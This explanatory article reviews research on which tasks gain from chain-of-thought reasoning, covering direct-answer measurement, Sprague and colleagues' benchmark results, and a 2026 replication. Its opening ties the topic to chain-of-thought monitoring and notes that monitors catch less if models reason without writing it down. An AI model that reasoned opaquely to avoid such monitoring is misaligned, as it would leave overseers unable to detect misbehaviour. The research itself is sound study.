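# Which tasks benefit from chain-of-thought, and what that shows about reasoning in a single pass

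## What does it mean to answer with and without a chain of thought?

A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a language model writes before it gives its answer. A direct answer has no written reasoning before it. Researchers have known since 2022 that large models get many kinds of question right more often when they write out the steps first. Comparing the two kinds of answer on the same questions shows where the writing helps and gives a rough idea of how much a model can work out internally. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, propose that developers read models' chains of thought to catch misbehaviour, but this will catch less if models can do a lot of reasoning without writing it down.

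*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its prompts with a question from AQuA, a collection of algebra word problems. If 30% of people own a television, and 24% of those owners have four or more, what percentage of people own four or more? The answer is 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072, or 7.2%, which is option D of five. A model that answers directly writes "D" with nothing before it, while a model using a chain of thought writes out the multiplication first.

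### Tokens, layers and forward passes

Language models process text as tokens, which can be short words, parts of longer words, a few digits or punctuation marks. Each token enters the model as a vector (a list of numbers), which then passes through a stack of layers. Nearly all current models are transformers, in which each layer uses attention to let every position in the text draw information from earlier positions, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Designers fix the number of layers before training. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) compares three open models with 28, 32 and 64 layers.

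A forward pass is one run of the input through all the model's layers. The model converts the final-layer vector at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks one. Each pass therefore produces a single token, which the software appends to the text before running the model again. This repeats until the answer is complete.

Within a single pass, each layer works on the output of the layer before it, and nothing goes back to an earlier layer. As a simplified example, suppose a model computes the product 0.072 at layer 20, but the parameters that turn a decimal into a percentage are in layer 5. Layer 5 can't use the product in that pass because it has already run. If the model writes "0.072", however, the next pass takes in the number at the first layer, and layer 5 can work on it. Korbak and colleagues describe the chain of thought as a working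 memory because it is the only way for information to get from later layers to earlier ones.

Through attention, a new pass can use the activations (internal vectors) that the model computed at earlier positions, as well as the written token. But each layer can only use what the layers below it produced at those positions, so attention can't carry information from a higher layer to a lower one.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, describe a forward pass as doing a vast amount of computation in parallel across all positions, but only a limited amount in sequence. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that the longest sequence of steps a standard transformer can compute without writing anything down is proportional to its number of layers. A longer chain of thought adds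 more passes, each of which starts from what the earlier ones wrote.

Writing out a step loses information, because a token carries less than the vector it comes from. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes how the model reduces the final layer's vector to one vocabulary item, which it must then read back as ordinary text. Some experimental systems skip this reduction and feed the vector itself back in, a technique called latent reasoning. Such a system can take many steps in sequence without writing any of them, so comparing its answers with and without a chain of thought no longer shows what it can do in a single pass.

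### Prompted chains and trained chains

Chains of thought were first produced by prompting. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples before each maths question. In an ordinary prompt of this kind, each example contains only a question and its answer. Wei and colleagues added the reasoning between the two, and large models imitated the format on the new question without further training. When the examples gave the reasoning after the answer, accuracy stayed at about the level of ordinary prompting. This is consistent with how the models generate text, since a token cannot influence the tokens before it. A model that writes "D" and then explains its choice has therefore answered directly, even if the explanation is good.

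Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples. They added the words "Let's think step by step", let the model write, and then prompted it again with a phrase like "Therefore, the answer is" to get an answer they could score. On MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, the accuracy of an early OpenAI model (text-davinci-002) rose from 17.7% to 78.7%.

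Developers have since built this behavior into the models. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) note in *To CoT or not to CoT?* that systems like ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 write out their steps by default when given a reasoning problem. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 go further, because their developers train them, usually by reinforcement learning, to write at length before answering. This training rewards a correct final answer, and as Korbak and colleagues explain, it shapes the chain only indirectly, through what the chain contributes to that answer. When an ordinary chat model is prompted for a chain, its training instead pushes the chain to look helpful and harmless, like the rest of its output. Results on one kind of chain may therefore not apply to the other, and much of the evidence from before 2025 concerns prompted chains.

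### How to get a direct answer

If models write out their steps by default, a researcher who wants a direct answer has to prevent them from doing so, most simply by asking. Sprague and colleagues use prompts with instructions such as "immediately generate the answer", then check that the answer appears early in the output. For each model and dataset, they also adapt the program that extracts the answer, so that answers aren't marked wrong because of an odd format.

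That precaution matters because the phrase that elicits the final answer can change the result. Kojima and colleagues tested the same model twice on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several unstated steps, changing only that phrase. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was 12.7% with a phrase fitted to the answer format and 54.3% with a plain "The answer is". Guessing would score about 50%, so the lower figure presumably reflects outputs that contained no usable yes or no. With a chain, accuracy barely changed (54.8% and 52.3%). The chain therefore appeared to add 42 points with the fitted phrase and subtract 2 with the plain one.

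Another method is to limit the length of the output. Kurtulush combines a direct-answer prompt with a cap of 32 tokens for three benchmarks: GSM8K (grade-school maths word problems), MMLU (exam questions from 57 subjects) and the Challenge portion of ARC (school science questions). The cap is 64 tokens for the MATH benchmark and 256 for HumanEval, where the model must write a working Python function. With a chain of thought, the cap is 2,048 tokens. The method is weakest on HumanEval, as Kurtulush acknowledges, because 256 tokens leave room for a good deal of intermediate work.

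Without the prompt, a cap can cut a model off before it reaches an answer. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a run in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered GSM8K questions under different caps. It scored 0.08% at 8 tokens and 2.27% at 64, and both caps cut off every response. At 1,024 tokens it scored 93.18%. The two low scores don't measure how well the model answers without writing out its reasoning, because it was stopped mid-sentence. This problem has little effect on Kurtulush's figures. Qwen-2.5-7B, an older model, got 23.1% of GSM8K right under the 32-token cap, and fewer than 1% of all direct answers had an unreadable format.

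Lanham and colleagues rely less on the model following instructions. They write the start of its reply themselves, up to "The single, most likely answer is (", so the next token has to be the answer. They then read off the probability the model assigns to each letter.

Reasoning models are harder to get a direct answer from. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on GSM8K under an explicit instruction not to reason. The ordinary chat version wrote 24 tokens on average and the reasoning version wrote 575. Reasoning models put their reasoning in a separate block between two markers, so researchers try to make them skip the block. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) fills it with a single sentence to the effect that the thinking is over, and *AdaptThink* (2025) forces the closing marker as the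 first token. The model may still write out a solution before its final answer, so a score with "thinking off" is not necessarily a direct-answer score. On the television question, for example, it could write "24% of 30% is 0.072" in the visible reply, which is still a chain of thought.

### Is a direct answer really a single pass?

Answering without a chain of thought is often only approximately a "single pass", because an answer of *m* tokens takes *m* forward passes. Kurtulush says the term is shorthand. If the television question asks for a letter, "D" is one token and the term is exact. If it asks for the number, "7.2%" probably takes three or four tokens, and the pass that produces the "2" has the "7" in its input. Sprague and colleagues give the example of 1854, which a model may write as "185" followed by "4". *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) makes a related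 point about experiments with small transformers: a single reasoning step can span several tokens, so even a very short output may have some intermediate structure.

Producing a few digits differs little from answering in a single pass, but the difference grows with the number of tokens the model is allowed. The calculation "0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072 = 7.2%" takes roughly twenty tokens, so under a 32-token cap only the prompt keeps the model from writing it out. Multiple-choice letters give the cleanest test of a single pass, but they let the model guess.

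### The gain and the change rate

When a model answers each question twice, once directly and once with a chain of thought, we can compare the answers in two ways. The chain-of-thought gain is accuracy with the chain minus accuracy without it, in percentage points. The change rate is the share of questions on which the two answers differ, whether or not either is right. Lanham and colleagues use the change rate as an indicator of how much a model relies on its chain.

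Of *n* questions, let *u* be the number that the chain turns from wrong to right, *d* the number it turns from right to wrong, and *s* the number on which it replaces one wrong answer with another. Let *k* be the number that are right both ways. Accuracy with the chain is (*k* + *u*)/*n*, and direct accuracy is (*k* + *d*)/*n*. Subtract, and *k* drops out:

gain = (*u* − *d*)/*n*

change rate = (*u* + *d* + *s*)/*n*

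Here is an invented set of 100 questions, with the television question to show what each row means.

| Direct answer | Answer with a chain | Television question | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | B, then D | 20 |
| Right | Wrong | D, then C | 19 |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | B, then C | 5 |
| Right | Right | D both times | 40 |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | B both times | 16 |

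Direct accuracy is 59% and accuracy with the chain is 60%, a gain of 1 point. But the answer changed on 20 + 19 + 5 = 44 questions, a change rate of 44%, so the gain alone doesn't show how much the chains affected the answers.

A single error can produce the second row, where reasoning makes the answer worse. Lanham and colleagues planted an error in the television chain, changing 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 20% of 30% and got 6%. That was not one of the options, and it chose (C), 4.67%.

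The change rate is always at least the size of the gain, because the difference between *u* and *d* is at most *u* + *d*, and adding *s* can only make the total larger. The change rate equals the size of the gain only when *s* is zero and either *u* or *d* is also zero. A large gain therefore means that many answers changed, but a gain of zero can occur with any change rate from 0 to 100%.

A chain of thought can change many answers without changing accuracy. On 800 ARC questions, Kurtulush found that it turned 39 of Qwen-2.5-7B's answers from wrong to right and 39 from right to wrong. Accuracy was 90.5% with and without the chain, but at least 78 answers (9.75%) changed. The total may be higher because the published counts leave out changes from one wrong answer to another. On MMLU, 80 of the same model's answers became right and 44 became wrong, so accuracy rose by about 4.5 points while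 at least 15.5% of answers changed.

AQuA, the source of the television question, has a much wider gap, at 15 points. The 175-billion-parameter model that Lanham and colleagues tested scored 28% without a chain of thought and 43% with one, and the chain changed its answer more than 60% of the time. Random guessing among the five options would score 20%, so many of the direct answers were probably not much better than guesses, which a chain of thought can easily change.

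A change rate also includes changes that have nothing to do with reasoning. Lanham and colleagues sampled their chains at random from the model's probabilities, so two runs of the same prompt could end in different answers. Kurtulush and Sprague and colleagues avoid this by always taking the most probable token. But the two conditions still use different prompts, and wording alone can change an answer. The proper baseline for a change rate is the share of answers that change between two differently worded direct prompts.

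## Which tasks gain from a chain of thought?

Maths and formal logic gain a lot from a chain of thought, and most other tasks gain little. Sprague and colleagues found this in September 2024 by collecting results from 110 published papers and running their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. The models they tested included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, which were current at the time. None was a reasoning model, so the results describe chains of thought produced by prompting.

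### Symbolic and non-symbolic tasks

Sprague and colleagues call a problem symbolic if there is a natural, generally accepted formal system for solving it. Arithmetic is such a system, so 12 × 4 is a symbolic problem. Other such systems are first-order logic (a formal language for statements with "all", "some", "and" and "not") and the languages that planning software uses. In their notation, a function *f* turns the question *q* into a symbolic expression *S* = *f*(*q*), and a solver computes the answer, solve(*S*). For the television question, *S* would be 0.24 × 0.3, and the solver could be a pocket calculator.

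Their example of a non-symbolic problem is a question from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The question asks where on a river you could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day. Someone could write this out in logic or build a physical simulation of a river, but there is no agreed way to do either.

Many tasks fall in between. MuSR, a set of long puzzles in story form, includes murder mysteries in which the murderer is whoever had a motive, the means and an opportunity. That rule is formal enough, but working out whether a suspect had a motive takes an ordinary understanding of people, which no solver can supply. Sprague and colleagues call such datasets semi-symbolic. The definition leaves room for judgement about what counts as "natural", and this matters for some of the results below.

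### What published papers had found

For the literature review, Sprague and colleagues took all 4,642 papers from the 2024 meetings of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and EACL and NAACL, which cover language processing. They kept the 516 papers that mentioned chain of thought at least twice, then read these for experiments that ran the same model on the same dataset with and without a chain. That left 110 papers, with 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. Where a paper tried several prompts, they took the best one for each condition. They left out models specially trained to write chains, methods that call the model several times, and systems that use outside tools.

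The tasks were sorted into 14 categories by description, without looking at the scores. The largest mean gains from a chain of thought were 14.2 points for symbolic and algorithmic tasks, 12.3 for maths and 6.9 for logical reasoning. Accuracy across these three categories rose from 45.5% to 56.9%, while accuracy across the other 11 rose from 56.1% to 56.8%.

Some tasks outside the three categories still gained a lot, and Sprague and colleagues list the ten largest cases. BIG-Bench Hard is first. They had classified it as mixed, although most of its problems are algorithmic, arithmetic or logical. Navigate, from the same family of tests, is classified as spatial reasoning but mainly requires counting steps. Moral Scenarios, a part of MMLU, is also among the ten. Each of its questions contains two independent questions, and the model must give one answer that covers both. Sprague and colleagues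 read this as a symbolic combination of two simpler problems.

That reading is a bit of a stretch, because combining two moral verdicts is hardly logic in the way that a proof is. But as in arithmetic, the model needs an intermediate result (the first verdict) while it works on something else, and a chain gives it somewhere to write that result down. Explaining outliers after seeing the scores is also risky, because a determined reader can find a symbolic element in almost any task.

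A few of the ten don't fit the explanation at all. ScienceQA, a set of school questions across the natural and social sciences, gained, but the reasons are hard to judge without scores by subject. One company's private dataset for rating dialogues also gained, although similar work on scoring essays found no gain. A task in which models state how confident they are gained too. These are exceptions among more than a thousand comparisons, and Sprague and colleagues present them as such.

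Published comparisons also don't cover a random sample of tasks, because researchers often test chain-of-thought where they expect it to help. Running every model on every dataset avoids this selection bias.

### Fourteen models on twenty datasets

Sprague and colleagues ran their own models without worked examples in the prompt and averaged the results in five categories. They use "soft reasoning" for questions that rely on common sense and natural language but need more than a simple inference.

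| Category | Examples | Direct answer | With a chain | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | GSM8K, MATH | 22.6% | 50.2% | 27.6 |
| Symbolic | BIG-Bench Hard, FOLIO | 45.2% | 56.1% | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | MMLU, ARC | 73.3% | 77.5% | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | MuSR, LSAT questions | 58.3% | 60.3% | 2.0 |
| Commonsense | CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA | 74.8% | 75.7% | 0.9 |

The reported mathematical gain is probably too low. One of the four datasets in that row is GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science where guessing would give 25%. Every model scored between 18% and 29% on it, both with and without a chain of thought. Llama 2 7B, the weakest model in most of the other tests, had the best score with a chain, so something was likely wrong with the test set-up. Without GPQA, the average mathematical gain is about 37 points.

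Sprague and colleagues cite individual gains in their text of up to 66.9 points on GSM8K, where Llama 3.1 8B rose from 18.5% to 85.4%, and 41.6 points on MATH, where Llama 3.1 70B rose from 22.8% to 64.4%. Their full results include slightly larger gains of 67.2 points for Qwen 2 7B on GSM8K and 45.3 points for GPT-4o mini on MATH.

How much a model gains also depends on how good it is. Llama 2 7B only went from 4.0% to 4.2% on MATH with a chain of thought, presumably because it couldn't carry out the steps even when it wrote them down. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 33.9 points on GSM8K, where it had less room to improve because it already got 62.2% right with a direct answer.

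Chain-of-thought slightly lowered average accuracy on CommonsenseQA, from about 79% to 78%, and nine of the 14 models did worse with it. On the reading-comprehension questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance exam, average accuracy stayed between 73% and 74% with or without it. The models could answer most questions on both tests directly.

A gain near zero can also mean that the model fails both with and without a chain of thought. Until 2024, the LSAT had a section of logic games, and Sprague and colleagues print one of them. Eight students are candidates to give six reports over three days, under rules such as "Neither Olivia nor Robert can give an afternoon report", and the model must pick the one schedule out of five that follows the rules. Accuracy on this section averaged 26% for direct answers and 28% with a chain of thought, while guessing would score 20%.

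These games look symbolic by the definition above, since a short program could check the five schedules against the rules. Sprague and colleagues nevertheless filed them under soft reasoning with the rest of the LSAT, which makes the overall pattern look slightly cleaner than it is. Llama 3.1 70B's chain on the printed example suggests why there was so little gain. The model misses that the first schedule breaks a rule by putting Robert in an afternoon, then objects that George doesn't speak on Tuesday, which the rules allow. It still picks the right option, but a model that applies rules this loosely won't gain much from writing out more steps.

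Changing the prompt made little difference. Four common ways of asking for a chain of thought gave similar results for Llama 3.1 8B on seven datasets. Adding worked examples also left the pattern unchanged, except on Team Allocation, a part of MuSR in which the model assigns people to jobs. Without examples, the chain lowered accuracy for ten of the 14 models. With an example in the prompt, the chain raised accuracy from 63.6% to 89.2% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 54.4% to 90.0% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Sprague and colleagues think the task's final step is hard to follow from the instructions and clearer from an example. If so, these models could do the task with a chain once they understood what it required.

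### Which of the small gains are real?

Sprague and colleagues used a paired bootstrap to check whether the small gains in knowledge, soft reasoning and commonsense could be due to chance. In a bootstrap, you draw questions at random from a dataset, putting each one back before drawing the next, until you have a new set of the original size. You calculate the gain on that set, then repeat the process many times to see how often the gain disappears. "Paired" means that each question is drawn together with both of its answers, one with a chain of thought and one without, so drawing many easy questions helps both conditions equally.

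Testing 14 models on the 13 datasets in these categories gave 182 tests. With the usual threshold of 0.05, about nine of them would pass by luck even if chain-of-thought never helped. A Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, so a gain counted as significant only if its p-value was below 0.05 / 182, or about 0.00027.

Fifty-nine of the 182 comparisons, or about 32%, showed a significant gain. Of these, 26 were on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU Pro, out of a possible 28. Ten models gained on StrategyQA and six on MuSR. The other 17 gains came from the 126 comparisons on the remaining nine datasets and showed no clear pattern.

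So the claim that chains help "mainly" on maths and logic holds, but they sometimes help elsewhere too. The threshold is also so strict for small datasets that it can miss real gains. MMLU has thousands of questions, so a gain of three points shows up clearly. Each part of MuSR has only about 250, so a real gain of five points would usually fail the test.

The gains on StrategyQA and MuSR aren't surprising, because both benchmarks were designed to require several steps of reasoning. To answer StrategyQA's question about whether Aristotle used a laptop, you need to know when he lived and when laptops appeared. On MuSR's murder mysteries, which are written in natural language, GPT-4o rose from 70.8% to 87.6% with a chain of thought. Sprague and colleagues argue that StrategyQA gains little compared with maths because each of its steps is easy to carry out. In the Aristotle example, the model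 has to recall two dates and compare them, which needs no careful tracking.

Their StrategyQA figures fit this, since it was mostly the weaker models that gained. Mistral 7B went from 55.8% to 66.1%, while GPT-4o fell from 85.5% to 84.5%. This is probably because the stronger model can already do the recall and the comparison internally. But not every gain on this dataset reflects better reasoning. Llama 2 7B rose from 31.2% to 39.5%, but the questions are yes-or-no, so both scores are below the 50% expected from random guessing.

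Answer formats also cause some false gains. On the harder ARC questions, GPT-4o mini appeared to gain 10.7 points from a chain of thought, and Qwen 2 7B 8.6 points. But the program that extracts answers couldn't read 10.0% of GPT-4o mini's direct answers and 10.7% of Qwen 2 7B's, compared with none and 0.7% when they used a chain. These failures could account for most of the apparent gain.

### The equals sign in MMLU

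MMLU and MMLU Pro account for nearly half of the significant gains. Sprague and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words in each question and in the model's chain to predict which of these benchmarks' questions the model would get wrong without a chain but right with one. The classifier did no better than simply checking whether the question or the chain contained an equals sign, a feature the classifier had identified.

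They then split the questions by that feature. For GPT-4o, the group with an equals sign made up 10.3% of MMLU questions and contributed 2.4 of the model's total gain of 4.2 points. That is a gain of about 23 points on those questions, compared with about 2 on the rest.

Sprague and colleagues report that questions with an equals sign account for as much as 95% of the gain from chain-ofthought on MMLU, but the share varies widely between models, and 95% is near the top. It was 100% for Qwen 2 7B and 94% for Llama 3.1 70B, but 58% for GPT-4o, 29% for Mistral 7B and 10% for Llama 2 7B. The median over the 14 models is about 62%. On MMLU Pro, which involves far more calculation, the shares run from 51% to 98%, with a median of about 89%.

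A more basic problem with the analysis is that the equals sign can come from the model's own chain of thought. A word problem about wages, for example, may contain no equals sign. If the model writes "8 × 18 = 144", the question goes into the equals-sign group. If the model fails to set up the calculation and writes only prose, the same question goes into the other group, probably with a wrong answer. The split therefore depends partly on whether the model managed to calculate, which is part of what the split is supposed to explain. This will tend to make the equals-sign group look better than maths questions as a whole would.

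The sizes of the groups show that this happens. The share of MMLU Pro questions counted as having the sign ranges from 35.2% for Llama 3.1 8B to 44.1% for GPT-4o. It would be about the same for every model if the sign appeared only in the questions. Part of the difference could arise because Sprague and colleagues dropped questions when the model gave no final answer, which happened more often with Llama 3.1 8B. On MMLU there were few such cases, and the share still varies from 8.3% to 10.9%.

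Llama 2 7B wrote equations about as often as the other models, but it gained roughly 6 points from chain of thought both on the questions where it wrote them and on the rest. An equals sign indicates that a model attempted a calculation, but a weak model's attempt may not help it answer the question.

The subject labels are better evidence because they don't depend on anything the model writes. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 46.8% to 88.4% on elementary mathematics and from 39.6% to 71.5% on high-school mathematics. On MMLU Pro, Llama 3.1 70B gained about 24 points each in maths, business and chemistry. Sprague and colleagues found that many of the business questions involved sums of money, which would help explain why business gained about as much as maths.

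The subject labels support the same conclusion as the equals sign, with some exceptions. The subjects with the largest reductions in error also include medical genetics, where Llama 3.1 70B went from 93% to 97%, and "miscellaneous", where Llama 3.1 8B gained 6 points. The medical genetics gain is a net change of four questions out of 100. The miscellaneous gain is harder to dismiss because it was measured on 783 questions.

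A commenter on the Hugging Face page for the paper by Sprague and colleagues raised a different objection. The Open CoT Leaderboard, which publicly ranks models by how much they gain from a chain, seemed to show strong gains on non-mathematical questions from AGIEval, a collection of exams. The commenter suggested that MMLU might show little gain because it mainly tests knowledge, or because models had seen its questions in training. Sprague and colleagues also took their LSAT questions from AGIEval, but they found a gain of only 2 points on the logic games and slight losses on logical reasoning and reading comprehension. The two sets of results may differ because of the models or the prompts, but the comment doesn't give enough detail to tell.

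### Planning and execution

Chains of thought help with maths, and they might do so by helping the model work out how to solve a problem or by helping it carry out the steps. Sprague and colleagues call these planning and execution, and designed an experiment to separate them.

A problem from GSM8K, which appears with its solution on Hugging Face (a site where developers share models and datasets), shows how the experiment works. A woman earns $18 an hour, and time and a half for anything over eight hours a day. If she works ten hours a day for five days, how much does she make? Planning means seeing that her regular and overtime pay need separate sums, and that five days of both make up the total. Execution means doing the arithmetic, which comes to $990. A plan in the form of a Python program could look like this:

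```
regular = 8 * 18
overtime = (10 - 8) * 18 * 1.5
total = 5 * (regular + overtime)
```

The program contains everything needed to get the answer, but none of the results. Sprague and colleagues compared five settings, all with worked examples in the prompt:

1. Direct answer: the model writes "990" at once.
2. Chain of thought: the model reasons in words, writing that regular pay is 8 × 18 = 144, that two hours of overtime at $27 make 54, that one day brings in 198, and that five days bring in 990.
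3. Plan, then direct answer: the model writes the program and then gives "990" straight away, without working through the lines.
4. Plan, then chain: the model writes the program, then goes through it step by step and notes each result.
5. Plan, then solver: the model writes the program, and a Python interpreter runs it.

They ran these on GSM8K and on GSM8K-Hard, a version of the same problems with much larger numbers. The accuracies for two of the four models were:

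| Setting | GSM8K, Llama 3.1 70B | GSM8K, GPT-4o mini | GSM8K-Hard, Llama 3.1 70B | GSM8K-Hard, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 39.1% | 32.8% | 12.8% | 12.3% |
| Plan, then direct answer | 42.2% | 39.3% | 15.8% | 17.4% |
| Plan, then chain | 94.7% | 92.0% | 49.7% | 51.5% |
| Chain of thought | 96.1% | 94.2% | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| Plan, then solver | 94.4% | 90.5% | 68.0% | 70.4% |

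When an interpreter ran the programs that Llama 3.1 70B wrote for GSM8K problems, 94.4% of the answers were right, so nearly all of the plans must have been right. When the model had to answer immediately after writing its plan, it got only 42.2% right, three points more than with no plan. When it worked through the plan step by step, it got 94.7% right. On these problems, then, the model can plan a solution but can't carry it out all at once, and the chain of thought helps mostly with execution.

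In the setting with a plan and no worked steps, the model writes a good deal of text before it answers, so this isn't strictly a direct answer. The text is relevant and usually correct, yet it hardly helps. The benefit seems to come from writing down intermediate results, such as 144 and 198, that later steps can start from. This is consistent with the limit on how many steps a model can take in sequence within one pass.

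The experiment doesn't rule out that chains sometimes help with planning. Grade-school problems are easy to plan, so there was little room for improvement. An ordinary chain also lets the model plan as it goes, choosing each step after seeing the last result. Llama 3.1 8B did better with an ordinary chain (86.4%) than when it wrote the whole program first and then traced it (78.7%). Finding the approach is often the hard part of competition problems like those in MATH, but Sprague and colleagues didn't run this experiment on them.

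### Why a solver does better

Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy with a chain of thought dropped from 96.1% to 47.8% when the problems used larger numbers. The method for solving each problem stayed the same, and only the arithmetic became harder. A chain divides a calculation into steps, but the model still has to get each step right by itself. It can reliably multiply 8 by 18 but not by a seven-digit wage, a calculation Python would get right.

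Errors also add up over a chain. The wage problem needs six calculations. If a model got each one right 99% of the time, and mistakes were independent, it would get all six right about 94% of the time. At 90% per calculation, it would get all six right about 53% of the time. These rates are invented, but they show how a moderate loss of precision in each step could nearly halve the score.

The solver's results also fell, from 94.4% to 68.0%, and arithmetic can't be the reason. The model may have copied long numbers wrongly into its programs, or some of the problems may have stopped making sense once the numbers changed.

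Sprague and colleagues describe a chain of thought as "a poor (but universal) approximation" to a symbolic solver. They also conclude that the solver wins in most settings, though the majority is small. Across four models and five sets of problems, the solver beat the ordinary chain in 12 of 20 comparisons. It did better for all four models on GSM8K-Hard, but only for Mistral 7B on plain GSM8K, because the other three were already so accurate with a chain that faulty programs caused more wrong answers than occasional slips in arithmetic did.

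The other three sets are logic problems. Here the plan is a list of formal statements, and the solver is Z3, a program that works out what follows from them. On the two sets from ContextHub, which presents logical rules in simple everyday language, the solver was more accurate than a chain of thought in seven of eight comparisons. On one of these sets, Llama 3.1 70B scored 67.5% with a chain and 91.7% with the solver. On FOLIO, where the model has to translate more natural sentences into first-order logic, all four models did worse with the solver. Between 17% and 47% of the translations wouldn't run, and Sprague and colleagues replaced the missing answers with random guesses. A solver can only help once the problem has been stated formally, which was the hard part of FOLIO.

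The strong evidence that chains help with execution comes from arithmetic, and the logic problems separate planning from execution less clearly. On the easier deductive problems in ContextHub, Llama 3.1 8B scored 23.0% when answering directly, 55.8% with a plan and an immediate answer, and 73.0% with a chain. The plan accounted for most of the improvement. But each question has three possible answers, so guessing would score 33%, well above 23.0%, and the plan may have helped partly by correcting a tendency to choose the wrong option. On FOLIO, Llama 3.1 70B's scores in all five settings were within five points of each other.

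### Limits of the comparison

A chain of thought takes far more computation than a direct answer. In the outputs that Sprague and colleagues collected, direct answers began within about the first 70 characters, while chains of thought often ran to a thousand characters before reaching an answer. They point out that a fair comparison would give both methods the same amount of computation, for instance by asking for a direct answer with several different prompts and combining the results. That would probably reduce the small gains on non-symbolic tasks. It would make little difference to a gain of 50 points on GSM8K, because a model that can't do the arithmetic in a single pass won't do much better with several attempts.

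Question format is a further complication, because it gave maths more room to improve. Fifteen of the 20 datasets offer a fixed set of options, and three of the four that ask for a short written answer are maths. Guessing raises direct accuracy on a multiple-choice test but adds almost nothing on GSM8K. Some of the other datasets had hardly any room to improve, such as the easier ARC questions, where GPT-4o answered 98.1% correctly without a chain of thought.

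Two results suggest that answer format isn't the main explanation. MMLU's maths questions are multiple-choice, and a chain of thought still improved accuracy on them a lot. MuSiQue asks for short written answers to questions that combine several facts. Models got about 64% right when answering directly, which left plenty of room for improvement, but they got about 62% with a chain of thought.

Only one dataset, BiGGen Bench, requires long free-form responses. A direct answer is hard to define there, since a long response can contain its own reasoning. Sprague and colleagues asked the models to write a plan first, then gave only the final response to another model to grade. Results improved mildly on average, but the effect varied widely between models. The share of good responses rose from 79.3% to 91.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell from 69.9% to 46.2% for Qwen 2 7B.

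The models may also have seen some of the test questions in training, which was a particular concern for GSM8K. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, a new set of problems of matching style and difficulty, to find out how much of the scores came from leaked questions. A model that has memorised an answer can give it without a chain of thought, so Sprague and colleagues would expect leaks to make the gain from a chain look smaller than it is. That could hide real gains on old commonsense tests. For GSM8K, leaks could also make the gain look larger, because the dataset includes worked solutions that a model could have memorised.

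Sprague and colleagues give several reasons to trust the overall pattern despite this. They included small models, which can memorise less, and recent datasets such as MuSR, and their literature review covers older models trained at various times. GSM8K-Hard is perhaps the best evidence, because an answer or solution memorised from GSM8K would have the wrong numbers, and the average gain was still about 31 points.

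Sprague and colleagues hardly tested long-horizon planning, where a model has to find a long series of actions that leads to a goal, such as arranging a trip under many constraints. By their definition, many of these tasks are symbolic, because they can be written in formal planning languages. They set aside the question of whether a chain of thought helps with planning, which researchers already disputed, to concentrate on tasks that people would normally put into words.

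## Does the pattern hold for newer models, and when does a chain hurt?

Chains of thought still add tens of points on maths and very little on multiple-choice knowledge tests. But reasoning models also recall simple facts better when they think first, which the 2024 results gave little reason to expect. On some tasks, a chain makes a model perform much worse.

Kurtulush repeated the comparison in 2026 with three instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests but not to reason at length. Each model answered 800 questions from each of four benchmarks, plus all 164 problems in HumanEval. Each cell gives accuracy without a chain, accuracy with one, and the gain in points.

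| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.1% → 91.1% (+68.0) | 13.8% → 73.6% (+59.9) | 39.9% → 93.8% (+53.9) |
| MATH | 16.8% → 84.3% (+67.5) | 4.7% → 63.3% (+58.6) | 31.9% → 87.3% (+55.4) |
| HumanEval | 74.4% → 45.7% (−28.7) | 51.8% → 61.0% (+9.1) | 62.2% → 85.4% (+23.2) |
| MMLU | 74.1% → 78.7% (+4.6) | 68.8% → 71.3% (+2.5) | 82.0% → 84.4% (+2.4) |
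| ARC | 90.5% → 90.5% (0.0) | 82.2% → 85.5% (+3.3) | 94.5% → 95.2% (+0.8) |

Memorised answers don't explain the maths gains. On GSM-Symbolic, which puts new names and numbers into GSM8K problems, the three models still gained about 60 to 65 points. Qwen-2.5-32B gained more on problems with more steps. Its direct answers were right on 54% of GSM8K problems with up to three calculations, 18% of those with four to six, and one of the 14 with seven or more. With a chain, its accuracy was above 91% in every group.

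Kurtulush predicted in a public registration that chains would be useless or harmful on MMLU and ARC, because the extra steps would only add noise. None of the six results showed harm. ARC was a weak test of the prediction, since the models were already so accurate that neither a gain nor a small loss would show up clearly.

The 28.7-point drop on HumanEval is harder to interpret, and Kurtulush doesn't explain it. Oddly, the 7B model's direct score is higher than the 32B model's, which suggests that output format affected the scores. The scoring program runs the longest block of Python it finds, so it could pick the wrong block when a chain contains several. The scores are also inconsistent, since a breakdown by difficulty implies that Qwen-2.5-32B solved about 16% of the problems when answering directly, while the main results give 62.2%.

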